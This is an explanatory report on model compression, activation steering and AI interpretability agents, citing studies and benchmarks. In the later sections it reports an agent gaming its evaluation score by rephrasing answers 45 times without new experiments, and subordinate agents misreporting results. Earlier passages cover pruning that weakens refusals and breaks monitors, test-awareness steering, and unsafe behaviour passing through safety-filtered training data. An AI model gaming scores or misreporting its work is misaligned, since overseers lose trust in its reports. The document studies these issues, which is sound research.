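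Distillation can destroy one skill and preserve another that seems equally dependent on the missing layers. In one study, DistilGPT-2 chose the right name to copy in only 35.2 percent of cases, and none of its heads had learned to do the copying. But it still reached 87.3 percent accuracy, compared with GPT-2's 94.0 percent, on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be greater than 32. GPT-2 makes this comparison with a head in layer 9. DistilGPT-2 has no layer 9, but it had learned a head with a very similar attention pattern in layer 4. A developer who knew which skills were likely to disappear could add training examples for them, though the study didn't test this.

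Compression can also weaken safety training. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compared Wanda with 4-bit quantization in models that answer questions about images. They compressed the part that processes the image and the part connecting it to the language model. In one model, LLaVA, accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 47.9 to 45.6 percent with quantization and to 42.0 percent when Wanda removed half the weights. Quantization also did better on the other two tests, even though 4-bit storage saves more memory than removing half the weights.

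Wanda pruning mostly preserved which components had the most influence, but it rotated the directions that represent particular features more than quantization did. For features shared by the original and compressed versions of LLaVA, the average similarity was 0.47 after pruning and 0.73 after quantization, where 1 means an unchanged direction. In a smaller model, the figures were 0.10 and 0.69. Pruning also sharply reduced how often the models genuinely refused harmful requests.

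The rotation could also cause problems for developers who use probes or steering, because a direction found in the original model may no longer correspond to the same feature after pruning. A company that tests a model, builds a monitor for it and then compresses the model would need to retest both the model's behaviour and the monitor.

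## Steering a model's activations to improve its answers

Researchers use steering to change a model's answers, whereas engineers who prune or quantize a model want its answers to stay the same. Safety researchers have used steering to study refusal and awareness of being tested, but it can also make a model more truthful, better at maths or less long-winded. For many purposes, simply asking the model for the behaviour is a competing option.

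### Making and applying a steering vector

In the simplest recipe, the steering vector is the difference between two averages,

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

and researchers change h to h + αv at a chosen layer.

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. The first tracks how brief the answer is. The second tracks its subject, with positive values for maths and negative values for history. Two brief answers have activations (5, 2) and (3, 0), which average (4, 1). Two long answers have (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average (1, 0). The steering vector is therefore

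v = (4, 1) − (1, 0) = (3, 1)

A perfect vector for brevity would be (3, 0). The brief examples happened to contain more maths, so this vector also pushes the model towards maths. The table shows the vector applied to a history question with the activation (1, −2).

| α | h + αv | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −2) | A long answer about history |
| 0.5 | (2.5, −1.5) | A shorter answer about history |
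| 1 | (4, −1) | A brief answer about history |
| 3 | (10, 1) | An answer that drifts into maths, or nonsense |

When α is 3, the small flaw in the vector is large enough to change the subject. The first number is also twice as large as in any of the examples, so later layers receive an input unlike those they learned to handle. In real models, too large an α produces incoherent text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models in *AXBENCH* and found that stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well with every steering method they tried. Steering too strongly in the earlier layers even made the target concept less noticeable in the answer.

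Steering vectors made from few examples are unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. With 5 to 30 training examples, vectors made from the same type of prompt varied enough to hide any real differences between prompt types. How well steering worked also depended on whether the model represents the behaviour as a single direction, which isn't true of every behaviour.

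Changing the steering strength α may change which task a vector steers a model towards, as well as how strongly it does so. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt deliberately optimised the vectors to have these effects, so the results don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way, but developers still need to test a vector at the strength they plan to use.

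### Truthfulness

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, an early use of steering to improve a model's answers. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes in the truthful direction as the model generated text. This roughly doubled the score of Alpaca, an early chat model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Stronger steering made the answers more truthful but less helpful.

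The method works only if a model's activations represent the truth more accurately than its answers do. Goodfire later relied on the same gap, but it used probes as rewards to train the better behaviour into the weights.

### Making a base model reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a reasoning model's skill its base model can show when steered, using nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, and four by distillation from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

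For each pair, the researchers made a small set of steering vectors:

1. They trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 entries, on the reasoning model's average activations for each sentence of its solutions. Each entry stands for a kind of step, such as checking a result, going back or setting a subgoal.
2. They fed the solutions to the base model and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens.
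3. For each kind of step, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token in those places. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.

To solve a new problem, the system runs both models on the text so far. If they predict the same next token, the system outputs it. Otherwise, it applies the SAE to the reasoning model's activations to select a kind of step, and the base model continues with the matching vector added to its activations.

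The researchers measured the share of the gap that steering recovered:

(steered score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

The table gives results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with accuracy in percent.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 5.9% |
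| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 22.7% |

Across three maths tests, steering recovered an average of 76 percent of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11 percent for the other five. Small models and easy problems raise the 76 percent average a good deal. For the two larger models, steering recovered about 90 percent of the gap on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but only 49 to 60 percent on the two harder sets.

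Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, because it rewards the model's own attempts. Distillation trains a model to copy a teacher that may reason in ways the model never learned. They acknowledge another possibility, that their way of training the vectors works less well for distilled models.

The method relies heavily on the reasoning model, which produced the solutions used to derive the vectors and has to run alongside the base model to show where to steer and which vector to use. To test how much these choices matter, the researchers randomised them for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, where the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap on MATH500 and GSM8K.

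| Change | ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B: gap recovered |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% for both |
| Random kind of step | 20% to 28% |
| Random places in the text | −8% and 28% |
| Random directions in place of the trained vectors | −28% and −13% |

Negative numbers mean that the base model did worse than with no steering. The method therefore needs both the trained directions and the reasoning model's timing. Running two models also takes more compute than running the reasoning model alone, which gives better answers. A practical version would need to decide when to steer using little compute, and Venhoff and colleagues mention other researchers who have trained lightweight probes for this. For now, the method is mainly a way to find out what training taught a model.

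### Shorter chains of thought

Reasoning models often write much more than a problem needs. In one case, a model used 603 tokens to add three short polynomials, stopping several times to check its sums, while a concise solution took 251. The extra tokens take time, cost money and use space in the KV cache.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used steering to shorten a model's chain of thought. They took 50 maths problems, had the model write its usual long solution to each, and had GPT-4o write a concise one with little English. They fed both versions to the model and recorded its activations at the last token of each. They then subtracted the long version's activations from the short version's and averaged the differences across the problems. To steer the model, they added the resulting vector to its activations at every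 token it generated.

To choose α, they estimated the largest value that satisfies

KL(p ‖ p′) ≤ 0.001

where p and p′ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after steering, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This lets them set the strength from the 50 examples instead of trying many values and inspecting the output.

When steered towards brevity, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used 67 percent fewer tokens on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 percent. QwQ-32B used 46 percent fewer tokens on GSM8K and 51 percent fewer on MATH500, where its accuracy rose by 0.4 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model finished its MATH500 answers 2.73 times as fast on average. Before steering, some of QwQ's longest answers ran past their token limit or kept switching between approaches, so they contained plenty of text to cut.

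These are large savings for one added vector, but the test conditions favoured the method. Azizi and colleagues took the 50 problems from the same datasets they used for testing, and both datasets contain only maths, where a few equations can replace a paragraph. The savings may be smaller on legal or medical questions.

Steering saved more tokens here than Chain of Draft, a prompting method that tells the model to keep each step to about five words. Azizi and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models often fail to follow instructions about length, so a method that doesn't rely on instructions could be useful.

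Developers could also target particular behaviours. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) made separate vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector increased the corresponding behaviour in distilled DeepSeek models, and subtracting it reduced that behaviour. Someone who wants shorter answers could reduce one behaviour and keep another, though checking and backtracking sometimes correct a wrong answer.

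### Prompting usually wins

AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, compares steering with ordinary ways of controlling a model. It contains 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model must work the concept into its answers to everyday instructions. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is

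3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

with a score of zero if any grade is zero. A fluent answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

The prompting baseline places an instruction written by another language model before the user's request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still uses this baseline and gives an example in which the model must mention programming constructs while explaining how to make a cake. The table shows scores for two of AxBench's four settings and the average of all four.

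| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

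Steering with the difference between average activations scored about a quarter as high as prompting. Training the vector, as ReFT-r1 does, helped a great deal, but ReFT-r1 was competitive with prompting only on the smaller model. The larger model was much better at following prompts but no easier to steer, which suggests steering could fall further behind as models improve.

Steering vectors did better at detecting concepts. Using the difference between average activations to recognise whether a text contained a concept scored 0.942, compared with 0.929 for asking a language model. Guessing would score 0.5.

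Later researchers blamed part of the SAEs' poor result on the choice of features, because many features that track a concept have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the SAE scores on Gemma-2-9B. Based on AxBench's original figures, the improved scores would still be at most about half of prompting's score.

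Anthropic researchers reported the same problem on their interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all looked as if they might be about blue. An engineer who chose by description could easily pick one that doesn't steer the model.

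*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) defended SAEs more strongly. It matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though overall they still did worse than prompting. But the paper kept only concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, and it took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't show that an engineer can find one for any concept a customer wants.

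AxBench may favour prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that the benchmark trains the vectors for maths concepts on maths problems but tests them on general instructions. This mismatch may hurt methods that need training, but it doesn't affect prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting had an advantage because developers had specifically trained the Gemma models to follow instructions. That is a fair objection to the scientific comparison, but a company choosing a method would have no reason to give up this advantage.

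AxBench also tests only behaviour that is easy to request, and doesn't measure whether steering improves reasoning or makes true answers more likely. Steering is more likely to help where prompting fails, as with a base model that doesn't reliably follow instructions or a reasoning model that ignores a request to be brief. The experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is another example, because telling a suspicious model that it isn't being tested may not convince it.

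### Single neurons as steering vectors

Training a steering vector requires examples and some computation, but every model already contains many such vectors. Each neuron's outgoing weights act as a steering vector that the model applies in certain contexts, and researchers can apply that vector themselves.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, November 2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, based on the texts that activate each neuron, automatic descriptions of it, and its contribution to the output. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods and needed no labelled examples. For detecting harmful text, the neurons were generally better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers.

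This result is less impressive because trained methods vary widely in quality. Their AxBench scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.543, so matching a typical one wouldn't bring neurons close to prompting. The main advantage of neurons is convenience, because an engineer could try one in minutes.

### New abilities or existing ones

A steering vector contains a few thousand numbers, too few to store much mathematical knowledge. Since a handful of these vectors raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on competition problems from 61 to 82 percent, most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the model's weights. Venhoff and colleagues cite another study that supports this conclusion, in which very small trained additions to a model's weights recovered 73 to 90 percent of reasoning performance.

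It is less clear that the base model could already reason. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding the vector made the reasoning model go back and reconsider, but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model apparently had the representation but did not use it to backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues may have succeeded because they trained their vectors to produce the reasoning model's tokens, in which case the vectors themselves supplied part of the missing connection between representation and behavior.

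Recognizing when to stop and check is also a large part of solving a hard problem. In this system, that ability comes from the reasoning model, which had to learn it in training. Steering can therefore bring out skills that a model seldom uses, but the best evidence for this comes from a system that relies on a more capable model to judge when to stop and check.

Steering matters for safety because evaluators may underestimate a model if they test only its ordinary behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, so someone with access to the weights might bring it back. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that steering could draw out dangerous abilities in open models, but they consider the added risk insignificant because fine-tuning can already do the same.

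### After the next training run

Most gains from steering look temporary, because a developer who wants the behaviour can train for it. The reasoning models in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment already outperform the steered versions on nearly every test. Azizi and colleagues list several training methods that shorten chains of thought, including reinforcement learning that rewards brevity. Once a model has learned to be brief, steering it with a vector for brevity shortens its chains of thought by less.

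A vector is also specific to one model, so developers have to make a new one after retraining. This takes little work with 50 examples, and steering could still be useful in the months between noticing a problem and releasing a model that doesn't have it. Steering would then bring the improvement sooner, but its benefit would end when the new model was released. The finding that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing could have a longer effect, but only if someone turns it into a cheaper training method.

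Evidence of commercial use is scarce. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, but only as a demonstration. The performance gains described above come from experiments on open models. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model and think this makes it less useful in production. Customers who use a model through an ordinary API can't steer it because they can't access its activations.

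Companies could be steering their models without outsiders knowing. If the steering vector v and its strength α are the same for every token, adding αv adds a constant to a layer's output, and a developer can store that constant with the other weights. The steered model would then run as fast as before, and customers could not distinguish the change from a little extra training.

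## What interpretability agents can do now

An interpretability agent is an AI system that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on another model's internals. It is usually a language model that writes and runs code. Such agents can now do every step needed to steer a model, which means choosing a part of it, guessing what the part does, testing the guess and deciding how strongly to intervene. At least one agent has started with an open question about a model and produced a measured improvement in that model's answers.

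### Mechanist's working loop

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system of the same name that consists of four agents and a coordinator. In their case studies, all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. A person supplies a topic and the criteria for success, and the agents then work in a loop:

1. The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies, and a larger one of 43 million papers from 26 fields, and proposes an explanation to test.
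2. The experiment agent chooses models, data, methods and measures, then writes and runs the code. It has a library of 32 standard methods, with notes on how each tends to fail.
3. The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from experiments that actually finished, and tests whether the conclusion survives a change of method, dataset or model.
4. If the conclusion doesn't survive, the iteration agent adds a review by another model, GPT-5.4, and sends the work back for a new hypothesis or a better experiment.

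The loop stops when the results hold up or the budget for revisions runs out.

### Belief heads

Mechanist's main finding concerns how models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. A test prompt might say that James believes hydrogen has atomic number 3, then continue with either "In reality, hydrogen has atomic number", where the right answer is 1, or "James thinks hydrogen has atomic number", where the right answer is 3. A model is marked correct if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so random guessing would score about 50 percent.

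To find the attention heads involved, Mechanist measured how sensitive the right answer is to each weight θ:

F = average over questions of (∂s/∂θ)²

where s is the log-probability of the right answer. It combined the scores of the weights in each head, set aside heads that matter for plain factual questions, and ablated the leading candidates. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, an open model from 2023 with 1 billion parameters.

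| Heads ablated | Questions about reality | Questions about beliefs | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 | 71% | 34% | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 21% | 100% | 8.23 |

Ablating random heads changed little. Without the three later heads, the model usually repeated James's belief even when the question was about reality, so these heads seem to shift the output towards facts stored in the model and away from claims in the prompt. The head in layer 4 seems to have the opposite effect.

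The layer 4 head may be doing something simpler than what Wang and colleagues call a theory of belief. The question about James repeats the wording of the sentence before it, so a model can answer by finding the earlier "atomic number" and copying what followed. An induction head does this without representing anyone's beliefs. Comparisons with random heads don't distinguish between the two explanations.

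### From the heads to better answers

The heads are useful for improving answers whichever explanation is right. Amplifying all of them at once would pull the model in both directions, so Mechanist trained a probe to recognise what kind of question the model is answering. The probe averages the residual stream over the prompt at two neighbouring layers, and gives a probability for each of three kinds: plain fact, reality despite a stated belief, and belief. Mechanist then multiplies the output of the matching heads by

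α = 1 + p (α_max − 1)

where p is the probability of that kind of question and α_max is the largest factor allowed. If α_max were 3 and the probe were 90 percent sure, the factor would be 2.8. If the probe considers a plain factual question more likely than not, it leaves the model alone.

Mechanist tested this on 149 facts that it hadn't used to find the heads or train the probe. It compared the results with those from a hint in the prompt that told the model whether to answer with the fact or the belief. The last two columns show how well each model did on the earlier set of questions without help.

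| Model | Gain from amplifying heads | Gain from prompt hint | Unaided, reality | Unaided, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 15.3 points | 1.6 points | 85.2% | 46.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 8.8 points | 3.1 points | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.5 points | 0.1 points | 99.4% | 79.4% |

Amplification turned only 1.1 to 1.4 percent of previously correct answers into wrong ones. A single system produced both the finding about the model's internals and the gain that came from it.

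Larger models gain less from amplification, partly because they make fewer mistakes. Assuming the error rates in the last two columns also hold for the test questions, amplification removed about half of the two smaller models' mistakes and a little over a third of the largest model's. Mechanist found no clean set of belief heads in the model that gained most, so that model's 15.3-point gain is weak evidence for Mechanist's explanation. In the largest model, answering questions about reality depended on about 25 heads instead of three.

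All three models are small and old, and they weren't trained to follow instructions, so it is easy to beat a prompt hint. The test used new facts but the same sentence patterns, so the probe only had to recognise phrases such as "In reality". Its task would be harder in ordinary conversation. But the problem persists in larger models. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost every question about reality correctly but only 49 and 55 percent of those about beliefs. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can amplify heads in those models, so it is unknown whether the method would help there.

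### Designing DNA

Steering has a clearer advantage in models that can't take written instructions, such as Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences. Biologists who want a sequence with a particular property usually have the model generate many and pick the best.

Mechanist's task was to make Evo 2 write genes for proteins with more alpha helices, which are coiled stretches of the protein chain. It searched the feature descriptions of an existing SAE, found a feature for helices and added it to the model's activations. Across 900 sequences, the average predicted helix content rose from 43.8 to 56.6 percent, while steering with a random feature left it at 43.2. Mechanist also tried different steering strengths and found that those above 8 produced more helices but far fewer sequences that could code for a protein.

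Another AI model predicted the proteins' shapes, and no laboratory experiment has confirmed the result. Generating many sequences and picking the best takes a lot of compute, and Wang and colleagues present steering as an alternative. However, they compared steering only with no steering and random steering, so it is unclear how much compute it would save.

Mechanist also found evidence that unsafe behavior can pass from one model to another through answers judged safe. It trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, had that model write new advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a second model on them. The second model chose unsafe answers to 48.6 percent of questions about laboratory images, compared with 18.3 percent for a model trained on a normal model's answers. This kind of transfer usually requires both models to start from the same base model, but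 the paper is inconsistent about which base model the first one used. The same agents used the same tools on this safety problem and on two performance problems.

### Testing claims from 16 papers

Wang and colleagues also tested how well Mechanist runs experiments. They took claims from 16 recent interpretability papers and asked it to test each one without access to the paper or its code. They gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and to AI Scientist, an earlier system for automating AI research. Three human experts then scored the work.

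Mechanist scored 87.2 percent for its use of data, 83.3 for experimental design, 92.2 for execution and 86.5 for analysis. These scores were about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code's and 31 to 38 above AI Scientist's. Some of the difference came from specialist knowledge. In one experiment that required a particular steering method, Mechanist used that method and tuned its strength on separate data, while Claude Code substituted a more familiar method and used a fixed strength.

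These scores, including Mechanist's 87 percent, measure the quality of the work, not the share of papers reproduced. The system knew from each claim what to look for, which removes much of the difficulty of research. Scores on safety were much lower, at 67.4 percent for Mechanist and 48.2 percent for Claude Code. The team that built Mechanist also designed the test.

### Searching for features

Other researchers have built benchmarks to find out which parts of the job agents do badly. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese, cats, tax filing and clinical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to find the best feature among the 131,072 in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. Agents could write their own test texts and see which features became active. The researchers compared each choice with a feature picked by human experts.

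They scored it in three ways:

- Rank measures how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept, with 100 for matching the expert's choice. If the expert's feature ranks 10th on average and the agent's 30th, the score is 100 × 2 × 10 / (10 + 30) = 50.
- Activation measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, where guessing gives 0 and perfect separation 100.
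- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's output when researchers add the feature, compared with the better of no steering and a random direction.

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
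| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

Agents can find features that detect a concept almost as well as the experts' choices, but their features steer only about half as well. The steering comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they could measure only activations and could not test steering before they submitted an answer. Some of the experts' features came from a public list of features that people already used for steering. An agent like Mechanist, which can test a feature's effect and adjust the steering strength, might do better.

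The agents' notes contain both good and bad science. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a cat feature and found one that was very active on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that the feature was active on those too, and correctly rejected it because it was detecting the letters c-a-t. But when the same model looked for a Portuguese feature, it designed the right experiment and misread the result, submitting a feature that was more active on its English control sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81).

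More searching didn't make up for such mistakes. Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it wrote an average of 39 test texts per task and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115. Across models, scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a broad index of AI capability, so newer models would probably do better. However, the benchmark doesn't include any Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, which now lead the field.

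### Explaining circuits

Finding a feature is a narrower task than explaining how several parts of a model work together. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the broader task in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers. Each transformer had learned a short known program, such as computing the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and known parts of the network carried out each step. The agents received the list of parts and some example inputs and outputs, and had to say what each of the 163 parts does.

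The agent follows a procedure called HyVE, which resembles Mechanist's loop. It observes a part's activity, proposes a role for the part, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and tries again if the test fails, up to three times. The table shows its success with four models.

| Model | Right category of role | Description of role (0 to 1) | Right overall task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
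| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but went wrong when testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but designed weaker tests. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, and better tools could probably prevent a good share of them.

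Khan and colleagues then tested three of the models on a real circuit, made up of ten parts of Llama-3-8B that help it add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions of the small transformers, had one correct and seven wrong. It often mistook parts whose activity matched the answer for parts that cause the answer. An engineer who relied on Gemini's descriptions to decide which parts to prune or amplify would mostly have changed the wrong ones.

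### Right answers without experiments

An agent can also give the right answer without testing how the transformer works. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the small transformers to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task in about 77 percent of cases, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the transformer in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activity, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the transformer.

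An agent's explanation of a well-known circuit may simply come from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on published circuits for six tasks. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each part of a circuit. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but overall no better than those the same model gave in response to a single request containing a fixed set of experimental results.

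When the researchers asked Claude about one of the circuits, which GPT-2 uses to copy the right name, it recited the heads and their roles without running any experiments. To see how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy held up until shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then fell sharply. So the agent was using the evidence, though its accuracy with fewer shuffled results could have come from either memory or good inference.

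The published answers weren't always right either, so an agent could lose marks for giving a more accurate one. Earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

One proposed test of an agent's groupings needs no published answer. Swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should barely change the model's output, so researchers can check whether the heads an agent has grouped together are interchangeable. On the circuit that Claude had memorised, the published groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28. The test does not check whether the agent has correctly described what the heads do.

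### When an agent chases the score

It is also uncertain whether the usual interpretability tools help agents much. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to describe SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The agent could write test sentences, look at weak as well as strong activations, and steer the model. They compared it with Delphi, a standard program that uses a language model to name features from the texts that activate them most. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6 percent and Delphi averaged 83.8 percent. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

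Human interpretability researchers with similar tools scored only 67.6 percent, which suggests a problem with the scoring. The score mostly depends on whether another language model can use the description to predict when the feature is active, and this rewards short, simple descriptions. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on one of the tests. A person who had noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 percent.

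The agent learned to optimize for the score. In one run it tested four theories, then rephrased its answer 45 times for a possible gain of 2 percent without running any more experiments. It rarely used steering, because knowing a feature's effect on the output didn't raise the score. Barez and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale. If automated interpretability helps improve models, and those models then do more interpretability, the scores may keep rising without any improvement in understanding.

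Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report better results for the loop of testing and revising. They ranked an initial description of each feature against up to four revised ones. With four revisions, a revised description would come first 80 percent of the time even if all five were equally good. A revised one came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the rankings are weak evidence about whether revision helps. Their examples are more persuasive. In one, the original description of a feature mentioned technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions added that the text had to be in informal French.

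### Open-ended research

Work on model internals often requires judgement about which question to pursue and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement using two unpublished papers. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate GPU credits. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

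Both questions were close to interpretability. One was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that predicts from tables is given unfamiliar data, and the agent looked for signals in the model's internals. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were sensible, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after 5 hours. The other tried a few signals from the model's internals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many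 of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They left more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its budget in just over two days. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make their papers look better. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported something, but the main agent caught it each time.

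Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disclose that some of them already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They didn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research, but they plan to test it and Claude Opus 5.

Agents don't always improve, even when they have a clear score to work toward. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game. The models could keep notes on what they had learned but hadn't improved after 30 attempts. In PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models to do better on a fixed test, GPT-5.5 needed prompting to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

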